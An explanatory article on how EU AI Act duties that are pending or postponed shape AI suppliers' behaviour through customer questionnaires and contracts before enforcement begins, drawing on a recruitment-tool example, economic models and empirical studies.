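# How AI rules change industry behaviour through customer procurement before they are enforced

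## What does it mean for a rule to act through customers before it is enforced?

Governments usually announce a rule for an industry long before they can punish anyone for breaking it. In the meantime, the industry's larger customers often start asking for compliance in the questionnaires they send suppliers before signing a contract and in the contract itself. A supplier may then change its product, or at least its paperwork, months or years before a regulator can enforce the rule. Meeting a rule before it can be enforced is called anticipatory compliance. For artificial intelligence, the main case is the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which the European Commission calls the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide in its overview *AI Act*. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and will not apply in full until August 2028.

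Suppose that in December 2026 a large bank in the EU wants software to help it screen job applicants. A supplier with thirty employees sells a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant against the job description and shows recruiters the top twenty. Before signing, the bank sends the supplier a questionnaire that covers the AI Act as well as the usual items on security and insurance. The bank asks how often the tool ranks suitable applicants too low, whether the supplier measured this separately for women or for people with disabilities, what data it used to train the tool, and whether a recruiter can overrule the score. The Act will require suppliers of recruitment tools to have answers to most of these questions, but only from 2 December 2027. Until then, no authority can fine the supplier under the Act for lacking them. But the bank can buy from someone else, which may worry a firm of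 thirty people more than a fine would.

### From proposal to enforcement

An EU regulation goes through five stages. The Commission proposes it, and the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) adopt it. It then enters into force, which means only that it exists as law. Its duties apply later, and firms must then obey them. Enforcement comes last, when an authority uses its power to investigate and fine.

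These stages can be years apart. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU published the final text on 12 July 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August but did not yet require companies to do anything.

A rule can apply before it can be enforced. Developers of general-purpose models (the large models behind chatbots, which other firms build products on) have had duties under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that its power to enforce them began a year later. During that year, developers of the most advanced models had a legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Commission could not fine them for neglecting it. The Commission reports that most of these developers signed a voluntary code of practice and are implementing it. This is some evidence that firms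 act without enforcement, but it doesn't show that customers prompted them to act.

Even now, the Commission's AI Office may not use its formal powers for a while. It has worked mainly through technical talks with companies and expects to use the powers only when talks fall short, according to *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) finds it difficult to predict how the Office will use its powers.

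Four kinds of unenforced rule can reach a supplier through its customers. A pending rule is one that legislators have proposed or adopted but whose duties do not yet apply. For example, Parliament and Council were still negotiating the Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, when the AI amendments took effect in July 2026, as the law firm White & Case noted in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A postponed rule is a pending rule whose start date has been moved back. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for recruitment tools. Postponed rules are a separate category because firms may already have spent money preparing for the original date. Supervisory guidance is a regulator's statement of good practice that is not binding in itself, such as US bank regulators' guidance on model risk. The fourth kind is a rule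 that applies in full but that hardly anyone enforces, such as New York City's law on automated hiring tools.

All four look much the same to the supplier, who receives the same sort of questionnaire in each case. They differ in what the buyer can truthfully say when the supplier objects. With a pending rule, the bank can answer that the supplier will have to do the work by a known date anyway. With guidance, the bank can point only to what its own supervisor expects of it. After a postponement, any date the bank cites is less convincing.

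### Who has the duty and who has the facts

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for private use. In the example, the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer. These roles don't depend on company size. If the bank had hired a contractor to build the tool and put it into service under the bank's own name, the bank would be the provider and would have more duties.

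The length of that list depends on how the AI is used. The Commission's overview sorts AI into four levels of risk: banned practices, high-risk systems, systems with limited risk, and the rest. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product (robot-assisted surgery is one of the Commission's examples) or because its use appears in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment and credit scoring.

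The supplier probably cannot avoid the high-risk category by pointing out that a human recruiter makes the decision. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a matching tool that shows recruiters a "top 5 candidates" list. The Commission classes it as high-risk even though recruiters may override it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. Software that only schedules interviews is exempt, and a tool that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording falls outside the category altogether.

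*Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, lists the duties the bank will have. It must use the tool according to the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its performance, keep its logs for at least six months where the bank controls them, and tell applicants that it is using such a system on them. If the bank has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. A financial institution that follows the governance rules it already has under financial services law counts as having met the monitoring duty.

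Much of this depends on the instructions, which only the provider can write. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's edition, requires them to cover the tool's tested accuracy, the circumstances likely to reduce it, known risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, the measures for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. The bank could not work out most of this itself, because it never saw the CVs on which the supplier trained the tool or the results of the supplier's tests. It could run a trial on its own past applicants and catch gross errors. But it knows how well people performed only if it hired them, so it has no good way of telling how many strong applicants the tool would reject.

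The law helps the bank less here than it might seem. Providers must report performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", so they can dispute whether they must report the figures a recruiter would most want. Legislators also postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 26. In December 2026 the bank therefore has no right under the Act to any of this information from a provider of a high-risk system, and can get it only by asking.

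### The calendar

The dates below come from the amending regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Dates for provisions that the amendment did not change come from the original wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 113*.

| Date | What starts | Grace periods and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | No duties on companies yet |
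| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, staff AI literacy, the first eight bans | |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models; rules on governance and penalties | Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027; no fines for model developers until 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application; transparency duties; the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | Systems generating synthetic content that were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
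| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment | Older systems come under the duties only if their design changes significantly |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | The same exception for older systems |

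The duties that apply to the invented tool start at different points on this calendar. If it runs on a general-purpose model, the developer of that model already has duties and faces enforcement. If it chats with applicants, its supplier has had to make sure since August 2026 that they know they are talking to a machine, one of the transparency duties that the European Commission summarises in its guidelines on AI-generated content. The bank and the supplier have both had to support their staff's AI literacy since February 2025. A version that read employees' emotions at work would have been illegal since the same month. The high-risk duties, on accuracy, bias and human oversight, are still pending. So when a customer asks in a questionnaire whether a supplier "complies with the AI Act", a truthful yes may tell the customer very little, because the question covers both duties that bind the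 supplier today and duties that do not.

The exception for older systems could matter more to this supplier than the 2 December 2027 deadline. If it lawfully sells even one unit before that date, it may keep selling the same type and model with no new obligations until it significantly changes the design, at which point all the duties apply. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A supplier that redesigns an older tool to remove a bias may take on legal duties it would have avoided by leaving the bias in place. Most firms update software like this often enough that many will probably make a significant change eventually. Until they do, customers' questions may be the only thing that obliges them to produce evidence.

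### Why the dates moved

Under the original text, the duties for listed uses would have applied from 2 August 2026 and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027. The amendment delays the first by sixteen months and the second by twelve. Legislators signed it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline. However, Parliament's position of 16 June and the Council's decision of 29 June had already made the outcome clear.

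The official reasons for the delay are practical. In the recitals, the numbered reasons at the start of the law, EU legislators cite the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, and argue that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification. The standards were indeed late. A firm that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, so a late standard leaves firms unsure how to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, and the rest are still in development.

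Politics also played a part in the delay. In *EU AI Act implementation*, written for the ALFIE research project, the public policy professor Philip Haynes recounts that large technology companies lobbied for more time, that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, complained of over-regulation, and that some civil society groups saw a retreat from rights they had fought for. Unlike those groups, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment is mostly cosmetic and only buys time. (She counts the delay for listed uses as seventeen months; the official dates give sixteen.) None of this contradicts the official account. The standards were late, which gave people who wanted a delay for other reasons a good argument for one.

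The missing standards matter as much to the bank and its supplier as the new date. A bank that asks for proof of accuracy in December 2026 has no agreed European standard for it, so its staff or lawyers have to devise one, and the next bank may devise a different one. Even so, Recital 178 of the Act, which Springlex reproduces under *Article 113 Entry into force and application*, encourages providers of high-risk systems to start complying voluntarily during the transition, and the Commission's AI Pact invites companies to do the same.

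### Safer systems or paper compliance

Suppose the bank's questions prompt the supplier to test the tool on 1,000 CVs that experienced recruiters have judged suitable, half from men and half from women. The tool shortlists 300 men and 210 women. The supplier traces the gap to a penalty for career breaks and removes the penalty. When it repeats the test, the tool shortlists 295 men and 280 women. Applicants are better off a year before the law requires any change. If the supplier instead writes forty pages about its commitment to fairness and ships the tool unchanged, the bank's purchasing department may be equally satisfied. This is called paper compliance, meaning documents and procedures that satisfy a request without changing how the system behaves.

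To show that a system became safer, and not just better documented, one would want evidence of a change in the product itself, such as a retrained model or a withdrawn feature. One would also want results on the same test before and after the change, preferably measured by someone other than the supplier. Linking the improvement to procurement would take a comparison with similar suppliers whose customers never asked about safety, because AI tools improve for many other reasons. Signs of paper compliance would include more policies, certificates and completed questionnaires with no change in test results, or the same stock answer sent to every customer.

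Some cases fall in between. The supplier might report the 300 and the 210 honestly and change nothing, and the bank might respond by having its recruiters reread the applications of the women the tool rejected. The tool would be as biased as before, but fewer women would lose out. The improvement would show up only in whom the bank interviews, not in a test of the tool or a count of documents. Article 13 rests on the hope that better information leads deployers to use a system better, so a document can be useful even if the software stays the same.

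There are few direct measurements of how customers' demands change suppliers' behaviour before a rule is enforced. Documents are far easier to count than changes in behaviour, and many of the counts come from firms that sell help with compliance. The postponement of July 2026 offers a rough natural test because it moved the legal deadline but did not itself change what customers required. A supplier that stopped testing that summer had probably been responding to the deadline. If it continued, it was more likely responding to its customers, though it may simply have wanted a better tool.

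## Why would a firm act on a rule that does not yet bind it?

The questions a bank sends its supplier cost the bank money. Its staff and lawyers have to write them and read the answers, and the supplier has to run tests it might otherwise skip and passes some of the cost on in its price. In December 2026 the bank could leave the questions out without breaking the AI Act, because the high-risk duties do not apply for another year. Whether it should depends on what it would lose if the duties took effect and the tool did not meet them.

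### The buyer's sum

Say that asking now costs the bank €10,000. If it doesn't ask, and the duties later catch it with a tool that falls short, it has to pay for a rushed repair or move to another supplier and retrain its recruiters, at a cost of €60,000. Write p for the probability that the duties do catch it. Asking now is the cheaper choice whenever

cost of asking now < p × cost of fixing or replacing the tool later.

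With these numbers, if p is above one sixth, or about 17%, the bank should ask. A bank that puts p at 30% expects to lose €18,000 by staying quiet, so it should ask, but at 10% the expected loss is only €6,000, so it should not.

Asking a supplier questions costs much less than making repairs, so a buyer can have good reason to act on a rule that it thinks will probably never apply to it. A buyer who sees a one in four chance that the rule will apply sends the same questionnaire as a buyer who is certain, so the supplier can't tell them apart.

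The bank can easily overestimate p, though, because three things have to happen together. The duties have to start on 2 December 2027 as planned. The supplier has to change the tool's design significantly on or after that date, because otherwise the exception for older systems covers the tool. And someone, such as an authority or the bank's own supervisor, has to hold the bank to the duties. If these events are independent and the bank puts their chances at 80%, 60% and 50%, p is 24% and the bank should ask. If the bank comes to think a second postponement is as likely as not, the first chance falls to 50%, p drops to 15%, and the bank shouldn't ask.

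Some of what the bank learns is useful whatever happens to the AI Act, because any employer wants to know whether a tool overlooks good applicants. If that knowledge is worth €4,000 to the bank, the expected benefit of preparing for the rule has to cover only the remaining €6,000, and the threshold falls to 10%. The compliance officer who decides may also have a personal reason to ask the questions, since an officer who skips them and turns out to be wrong has to explain it to the board, but gets no credit for saving the bank €10,000.

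A supplier can have a commercial reason to answer a customer's questions regardless of enforcement. If answering costs €15,000 and the sale would bring in €40,000 of profit, the supplier should answer whenever refusing would raise its chance of losing the sale by more than 37.5 percentage points. It may therefore run the tests even if it believes nobody will ever enforce the Act. If the next customer asks the same questions, it can reuse most of the answers.

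### How long the contract runs

A rule cannot disrupt a contract that ends before the rule starts. The table compares three contracts for a recruitment tool, all signed on 1 July 2025, with the original start date of the recruitment duties, 2 August 2026, and the postponed date, 2 December 2027.

| Term | Last day | Against the original date | Against the new date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 30 June 2026 | Ends a month before | Ends 17 months before |
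| Two years | 30 June 2027 | Runs almost 11 months past | Ends 5 months before |
| Three years | 30 June 2028 | Runs almost 23 months past | Runs almost 7 months past |

If buyers acted on the calendar alone, the postponement should have removed requests from the two-year contract only. The high-risk dates never gave the buyer with a one-year contract a reason to ask. If it asked anyway, it had some other motive, such as discrimination law that already applied, a plan to renew, or a standard questionnaire it sends to everyone. The buyer with the three-year contract still has a reason to ask, but a weaker one, because it now faces seven months under the duties instead of 23 and might simply stop using the tool for that time.

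The pattern is different for AI in regulated products, whose compliance date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A hospital that signed a one-year or two-year contract for a surgical robot on 1 July 2025 would have had no reason to ask about compliance even with the original date, because the contract would have ended before it. A three-year contract would have run past the original date but ends a month before the new one, so the postponement removes the reason to ask.

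A postponement can't undo a questionnaire that a supplier has already answered. It can only remove later work, such as an annual test report or the questions at renewal. Buyers who sign contracts after the delay can plan around the new date. If the bank signs a one-year contract on 1 December 2026, it ends on 30 November 2027, two days before the duties begin. Going by the dates alone, the bank could wait until renewal to ask the AI Act questions. That works if it can really leave at renewal. Once its recruiters depend on the tool and its records are in the supplier's format, it might not be able to, and would in practice be committed for more than a year.

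### The case for waiting

The buyer's calculation compared asking now with never asking, but a buyer can also ask later. Suppose the bank will know for certain within a year whether the duties are going ahead. If they are, asking then will cost €20,000, more than today's €10,000, because the supplier will be busier and the bank will have less room to walk away. If they aren't, it spends nothing. Waiting then costs p × €20,000 on average, which is less than €10,000 whenever p is below one half. So a bank that puts p between one sixth and one half should ask now if its only alternative is never asking, but should wait if it can safely ask next year.

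The bank may also ask for the wrong thing. Most of the European standards for high-risk systems are still in development, so evidence that satisfies a buyer in 2026 may not satisfy an authority in 2028. If the supplier's answers have a 50% chance of matching the eventual standard, asking now prevents the later cost only half the time, and the threshold for p doubles from one sixth to one third.

Proposed rules often change or are dropped before they take effect. Chang, Kalmenovitz and Lopez-Lira (2024), in *Follow the Pipeline*, traced 42,934 proposals by US federal agencies since 1995. Of those resolved by spring 2023, 67% became rules, 30% were abandoned, and the rest were partly adopted and partly withdrawn. Agencies put about a quarter of all the proposals on hold for at least a year at some point. Successful proposals took 21 or 22 months on average and failed ones took 41, so buyers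 faced longer uncertainty over the proposals that failed. A buyer who acted on every proposal would have wasted at least part of the effort on about one in three.

These base rates for US proposals don't transfer directly to the AI Act, because legislators adopted it in 2024 and removing its duties would take another amendment. But for a contract of two or three years, a long postponement has much the same effect as a repeal.

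Firms respond to this kind of doubt by holding back. The think tank Equitable Growth, in *The unintended macroeconomic effects of U.S. climate policy uncertainty*, reports that when firms are unsure about future climate rules, they postpone investment and scale back production plans, and output and employment fall. Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2022), in *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, modelled how owners of US coal plants decided whether to install new technology or close in response to a federal limit on mercury and other toxic emissions. They inferred from these decisions how likely the owners thought enforcement was, and found that this perceived probability fell to 43%. A bank that put the probability of enforcement at 43% would ask now under the simple calculation but wait under the fuller one.

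By the same estimate, earlier certainty would have been worth $1.39 billion to the plants' owners, but it would also have raised the cost of pollution by between $0.65 billion and $1.78 billion. It would have cut pollution only if the plants had been unlikely to close. The probable reason is that the threat of the rule closed some dirty plants that would otherwise have kept running. An uncertain rule can therefore have some of its effect by making firms give up an activity rather than improve it. An AI supplier could likewise withdraw its CV-ranking tool from the EU because it isn't sure what the law will require.

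### When a deadline loses credibility

Legislators look at how ready firms are before deciding whether to keep a start date, so the bank may be able to influence a date it has so far treated as outside its control. In *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (1988), Kleit, then an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, worked out what follows if firms know this.

In his model, a legislature sets a standard for a date several years ahead. A firm can do the work early at low cost or at the last minute at high cost. Between those two points, the government decides whether to hold firms to the standard. If firms have done little by then, enforcement would be expensive for everyone, and a government that weighs costs against benefits will relax the standard. Firms can foresee this, so they do little, and the government relaxes the standard.

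Governments do sometimes get their way, and Kleit's explanation is that firms can't be sure who is in charge. The agency that runs the programme always wants to enforce, because it answers to the legislators who fought for the standard. The head of government might prefer to grant relief but may be too weak or too busy to overrule the agency. Call the chance that he can overrule it r. In the final round of the game, where a firm's own effort can no longer sway the decision, the firm does this fraction of the early work that it would do if it were certain of enforcement:

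(1 − r)(a + b) / (a + (1 − r)b)

Here a and b measure how steeply the costs of early and late work rise. If the cost of late work rises twice as steeply (b = 2a) and the chance of relief is 50%, the firm still does 75% of the early work it would do with no chance of relief, because being caught unprepared would be so expensive. If the chance of relief is 80%, it does 43%.

In the earlier round the firm's effort does influence the decision. A firm that has nearly met the standard gets no relief, because finishing the job is cheap, so a firm has reason either to comply fully or to miss by a lot. Kleit calculates that firms meet the standard only if r is below about 47%, assuming again that late work costs twice as much and that the government cares about the future about as much as firms do. If the government gives the next round only a fifth of the weight of the present one, as it might before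 an election, the limit falls to about 17%.

His real example is the fuel economy standards that the US Congress set in 1975 for cars from the 1978 model year onwards. In 1984 and 1985 carmakers asked for relief for the following model years, and the government granted it only after those model years had begun. By then it was too late to redesign the cars, so without relief carmakers would have had to restrict which models they sold. This strategy doesn't always work. In the 1970s carmakers fought US rules on pollution controls and gained some delay, but they did install the devices.

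The AI Act's postponement partly fits Kleit's model, since legislators cited the cost of keeping the old date. But the firms in that model know exactly what the standard requires and choose not to prepare, whereas AI suppliers were unprepared partly because they were still waiting for the technical standards.

After one round of relief, the firm in Kleit's model knows what kind of government it faces and does no early work the next time. Real firms would probably react less drastically, since a government with finished standards might behave differently. Still, some buyers will trust the new date of 2 December 2027 less than they once trusted 2 August 2026. That doubt is a second way for a postponement to remove requests, and it affects even the three-year contract, which the change of date alone did not. A buyer who used to put p at 25% and now puts it at 12% should stop asking, even though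 the contract still runs past the new date.

Kleit's model has no customers in it, but adding them shows how buyers who expect a deadline to hold can make it more credible. If large buyers insist on testing two years ahead, suppliers do more early work, which makes enforcement cheaper and gives the government less reason to grant relief. Suppliers that have already paid to comply also gain a motive to oppose a delay that would spare their rivals the expense.

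The same loop can run in reverse. When buyers expect a delay, they stop asking about compliance and suppliers stop preparing, which makes a delay more likely. Demands that produce only paperwork don't help either, because a document about fairness doesn't make a biased tool any cheaper to fix. Large buyers also put pressure only on the suppliers who sell to them. Suppliers whose customers never ask about compliance can reach the deadline unprepared and seek relief that would cover the whole industry.

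Kleit (1992) argues in *Enforcing Time-Inconsistent Regulation* that governments can use administrative procedures to commit themselves, since a rule that is slow to change is harder to abandon. The EU's procedure was slow and formal, but legislators still passed the delay in time.

Economists have used "anticipatory compliance" for something close to the opposite of Kleit's problem. In *Anticipatory Compliance and Effective Regulatory Activity*, Bose (1995) asks why many firms obey rules that inspectors rarely check. In his model, the regulator inspects more when it observes more violations, so firms obey to keep the inspectors away. These firms anticipate how the regulator will react under a rule that already binds them, whereas in the sense that matters for procurement, firms anticipate the rule itself.

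### What firms did about proposed rules

If firms reason roughly as the buyer's calculation suggests, they should respond more to rules that are likely to arrive and expensive to meet. Chang and colleagues tested this across most of the US economy. They used software to sort the federal proposals into 100 topics and measured how much of each company's quarterly earnings calls dealt with those topics. A company had high exposure when it talked a lot about subjects on which agencies had many proposals pending. They followed companies from 2008 to 2021, allowing for size, cash flow, industry trends and the burden of rules already in force.

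When a company's exposure to proposed rules rose by one standard deviation (a fairly ordinary swing), its cost of goods sold rose by 0.31% of its total assets and its overheads by 0.10%, while its net income fell by 0.1%. The burden of rules already in force raised costs by only 20 to 30% more. The response also varied as the sum predicts. Proposals that the researchers rated likely to succeed had more than twice the average effect, and unlikely ones had almost none. The response came mainly from proposals that the agencies had labelled significant because they raised new legal questions or would have an economic effect of at least $100 million a year.

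This is the broadest evidence that firms act before rules bind them, but it has gaps. Regulators don't pick companies at random, and a struggling industry could have both rising costs and more proposals aimed at it. The study controls for many such factors but can't rule them all out. Overhead figures also don't show what the money was spent on. An earlier draft, Chang, Kalmenovitz and Lopez-Lira (2023), found some signs of more hiring and research spending, but only in a small subsample. Capital investment fell, and nearly all of the decline came from proposals on subjects unusual for the agency that issued them. Companies seem to have spent money preparing for rules they could foresee and put off investments when they couldn't tell what was coming. Buyers of AI are now closer to the second situation.

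The cost effect was 30 to 78% smaller for companies above their industry's median size, probably because large companies can spread a compliance department over more sales. The sample includes only companies that publish accounts and hold earnings calls, so it excludes a supplier with thirty employees. The pattern suggests, though, that a pending rule would affect such a supplier more.

In the paper's 2023 draft, exposed firms spent more on lobbying, although the increase was not statistically significant. In the 2024 draft, exposed firms were no more likely to lobby, and among those that did, spending was about $100,000 a year lower for each standard deviation of exposure. The paper's suggested explanation is that lobbying brings a smaller return when a firm has many proposals to fight at once.

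*Anticipatory Effects around Proposed Regulation* (Hendricks, Neilson and colleagues, 2023) examines how banks responded while regulators discussed and adopted Basel III, the international rules on bank capital that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The working paper behind the study, *Responding to Regulatory Uncertainty* (Hendricks, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2015), focuses on the part of Basel III that covered mortgage servicing rights, which let a bank collect homeowners' monthly payments for a fee. The proposal made these rights more expensive for banks to hold. Affected banks first lobbied against the rule and made strategic changes to their financial reporting. Later, but still before regulators had finalised the rule, they changed their business to reduce its effect on them.

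The order makes sense if firms begin with the steps that are easiest to reverse. A firm loses little by writing to a regulator or making a new accounting choice if the rule then fails, but a sold business is hard to buy back. AI suppliers following the same order would write policies and complete questionnaires first and change the model later, if at all. A researcher who looked only at the early months would see paper compliance and might miss any later changes to the model.

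The banks' caution about irreversible steps now seems wiser. In March 2026, Dohnert reported in *Revamped Basel Proposal Not Attractive Enough for Banks* that new US guidelines would replace the special capital deduction for servicing rights with a fixed risk weight. Judging by the headline, this would still not tempt banks to return.

The study closest to procurement, *Real Effects of Proposed Scope 3 Disclosures* (Carter, Lee and Yu, 2025), concerns a requirement that was never adopted. In March 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, asked for comments on climate disclosure, and its questions mentioned Scope 3 emissions, meaning those from a company's suppliers and customers. A year later it formally proposed a Scope 3 reporting requirement that exempted smaller companies, but it dropped the requirement from the final rule in March 2024.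 Because of the exemption, the study could compare 1,549 companies that expected to report with 640 that didn't, using customs records of their imports from 2018 to 2023.

After March 2021, companies in the first group cut their imports from foreign suppliers relative to the second group, by volume and by weight. The cut came mainly from companies that didn't yet publish their emissions and those with spare capacity to make things themselves. The cut was larger among companies that also operated in both the EU and California, where similar rules were on the way, so the effects of pending rules in several places may add up. Checks showed that tariffs on China and the pandemic did not explain the result. Imports from the companies' own foreign subsidiaries, whose emissions they would have had to report anyway, did not fall.

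Many of these companies bought less from abroad, because a buyer can't easily check a distant supplier's emissions figures or write a contract that covers every case. Some may also have asked foreign suppliers for emissions data. The companies also talked more on earnings calls about producing in-house. A bank that doubts it will ever get reliable test results from a CV-screening supplier could likewise build its own tool, although it would then have the provider's duties. The customs records cover physical goods but not services, and software would not appear in them.

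Vehicle buyers avoided new rules by buying before the rules took effect. Sweden announced in December 2017 that from July 2018 it would subsidise low-emission cars and charge higher road tax on dirtier ones. Chen, Tebbe and Weber (2026), in *Anticipation Effects in Vehicle Markets*, linked every new registration from 2016 to 2019 to its owner. In the seven months between the announcement and the start, registrations rose 22% among individuals and 25% among companies. Afterwards they fell by 19% and 24%, so most of the extra purchases had been moved forward, though some would not otherwise have happened.

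All of the rise came from fossil-fuel cars, while people who wanted electric cars waited for the subsidy. The cars that companies registered early emitted 3.2% more carbon dioxide on average. Dealers added to the rise by registering polluting cars in advance to lock in the old tax. The estimated environmental cost was around $28 million, roughly a fifth of the policy's 2019 budget. Fewer people rushed to buy early where employers had installed charging points, presumably because switching to an electric car was easier for them.

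Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found a similar pattern in monthly US heavy-truck sales from 1991 to 2015. They estimated that buyers bought several thousand extra trucks in each of the months leading up to a 2007 emission standard, and about as many fewer in each of the months after it. They suggest phasing standards in or rewarding early compliance to avoid a sudden jump in price on a single date.

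The AI Act's exception for older systems gives firms a reason to behave the same way. A buyer who wants to avoid the duties would choose a tool that was on sale before the deadline and ask the supplier not to redesign it. In Sweden, the people who found compliance hardest had the most to gain from avoidance. If the same is true of AI suppliers, those with the weakest testing would be the keenest to release a product before the deadline and then leave it unchanged.

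Firms often act on a large scale before rules bind them, but much of what they do is aimed at avoiding the rules' effects, by buying early, dropping suppliers, leaving a line of business or putting off investment. None of these researchers observed a questionnaire or a contract term. Their data cover purchases, imports, accounts and changes of business, and the response to a pending rule usually appears in the regulated firm. What happens when that firm passes the rule on to a supplier is a separate question. Carter and colleagues cite one encouraging result, by Cho and colleagues (2025), who found that suppliers cut their emissions after customers began to disclose Scope 3 figures, though no rule required those customers to disclose.

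## How does a pending rule get into a supplier's contract?

Suppose the bank's head of recruitment wants to buy the CV-ranking tool. Several colleagues have to agree before the bank signs, and each can bring the AI Act into the purchase. A compliance officer classifies the tool by risk, the purchasing department sends the questionnaire, a model specialist checks the evidence and a lawyer negotiates the contract. Other firms divide this work differently, and in a small company one person may do all of it.

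### Before the contract

The compliance officer first checks how the bank will use the tool. It is high-risk because it ranks applicants, so the supplier gets the long questionnaire. A supplier of interview-booking software might get a few questions about security. For borderline cases, the officer can consult the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If the Act already bans the planned use, the bank does not go ahead with the purchase.

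The officer also has to make sure the bank doesn't become the provider by accident. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a buyer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A recruiter could do the last of these by setting up a general chatbot to score CVs without telling anyone. The chatbot's developer would then have to hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. But if the developer had clearly specified, even in one sentence of its terms, that the chatbot is not to be changed into a high-risk system, the bank could have all the provider's duties and no right to that help.

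None of this works if nobody tells the compliance officer about the tool. Abhishek Sharma has assessed about a dozen organisations that use AI. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, he describes asking a room to name every AI system in use and hearing three or four, until someone from human resources mentions a screening tool in pilot. His sample is small and his firm sells compliance services, but a free trial could plausibly bypass the purchasing department and its questionnaire.

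The questionnaire itself does not oblige the supplier to do anything. The supplier can leave a question blank, though the bank may then drop it from the list. A false answer may give the bank a claim for misrepresentation, depending on national law. The bank is in a stronger position if its lawyer attaches the answers to the contract and has the supplier promise that they are accurate. Without these steps, a careful test report has much the same legal weight as a stock paragraph about fairness.

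Next, the model specialist reads the supplier's test reports and may run the tool on old applications. If the results are like those in the earlier example, where the tool shortlisted 60% of suitable men and 42% of suitable women, the buyer could stop the purchase or make it conditional on the supplier fixing the tool.

The supplier may offer a certificate instead. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, including its policies, responsibilities and risk reviews. An auditor who certifies a supplier against it checks the management system, not whether this tool ranks women too low. It is not one of the European standards written for the AI Act, so it brings no legal presumption of compliance. A contract can still require the supplier to keep the certificate and report its loss. Sharma warns that a supplier's certificates can't replace the buyer's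 own records of who oversees the tool and what happens when it goes wrong.

### What the contract obliges the supplier to do

The lawyer's job is to turn the supplier's answers into contractual promises. A warranty is a promise that a statement is true, and if the statement proves false, the buyer can usually claim compensation without showing that the supplier was careless. Suppliers don't always agree to warrant legal compliance, and a warranty that the tool "complies with all applicable law" does little to bring a pending rule into the contract. Because the rule does not yet apply, the supplier can sign truthfully without having tested the tool's accuracy. The warranty covers the high-risk duties, once they apply, only if it lasts for the whole term of the contract and the tool does not qualify for the exception for older systems.

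A supplier can also warrant the tool's legal category. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* are sample terms for business contracts under English law, drafted in October 2024 by technology lawyers at law firms and at companies such as JP Morgan Chase and Accenture. In one version the supplier warrants that its product is not an AI system under the Act, and both sides promise not to suggest otherwise to any third party. The drafters note that a regulator can still disagree, and that neither side should accept a category without checking. A buyer should be wary of the promise not to suggest otherwise, because it has no exception for disclosures required by law, which the drafters offer as an option in a similar clause on general-purpose models.

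To get a pending rule's requirements into the contract now, the lawyer has to write them out as terms. The fullest public example is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), written for public bodies. Many of its terms are flow-down clauses, which pass the buyer's future duties on to the supplier. The table lists the bank's duties in Article 26 (European Commission edition) beside the terms that anticipate them.

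| The bank's duty from 2 December 2027 | Matching term in the model clauses |
|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | Supplier hands over instructions and technical documentation at delivery, and updates them with every substantial modification |
| Assign competent people to oversee the tool | Supplier builds in ways for staff to interpret, override and stop it |
| Use relevant and representative input data, where the bank controls the data | Supplier specifies the input data "when appropriate" |
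| Keep logs for at least six months | Supplier keeps the logs it controls for the whole contract and hands them over at the end |
| Suspend a risky tool; report serious incidents to the provider at once | Supplier corrects any breach of the clauses immediately and informs the buyer |
| Tell applicants that the tool is in use | Optional: supplier helps explain individual decisions |
| Inform staff and their representatives before using the tool at the workplace | None |

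A flow-down clause does not transfer the bank's legal duty to the supplier. If the supplier deletes the logs, an authority can still ask the bank why they are missing, and the bank then has a claim against the supplier.

Article 26 requires the bank to tell the provider about a serious incident, but the bank also needs to hear from the provider, for example when the same tool fails at another employer. The model clauses require the supplier to have procedures for reporting serious incidents, but they set no deadline for telling the buyer. A lawyer who wants notice within 48 hours has to add that term.

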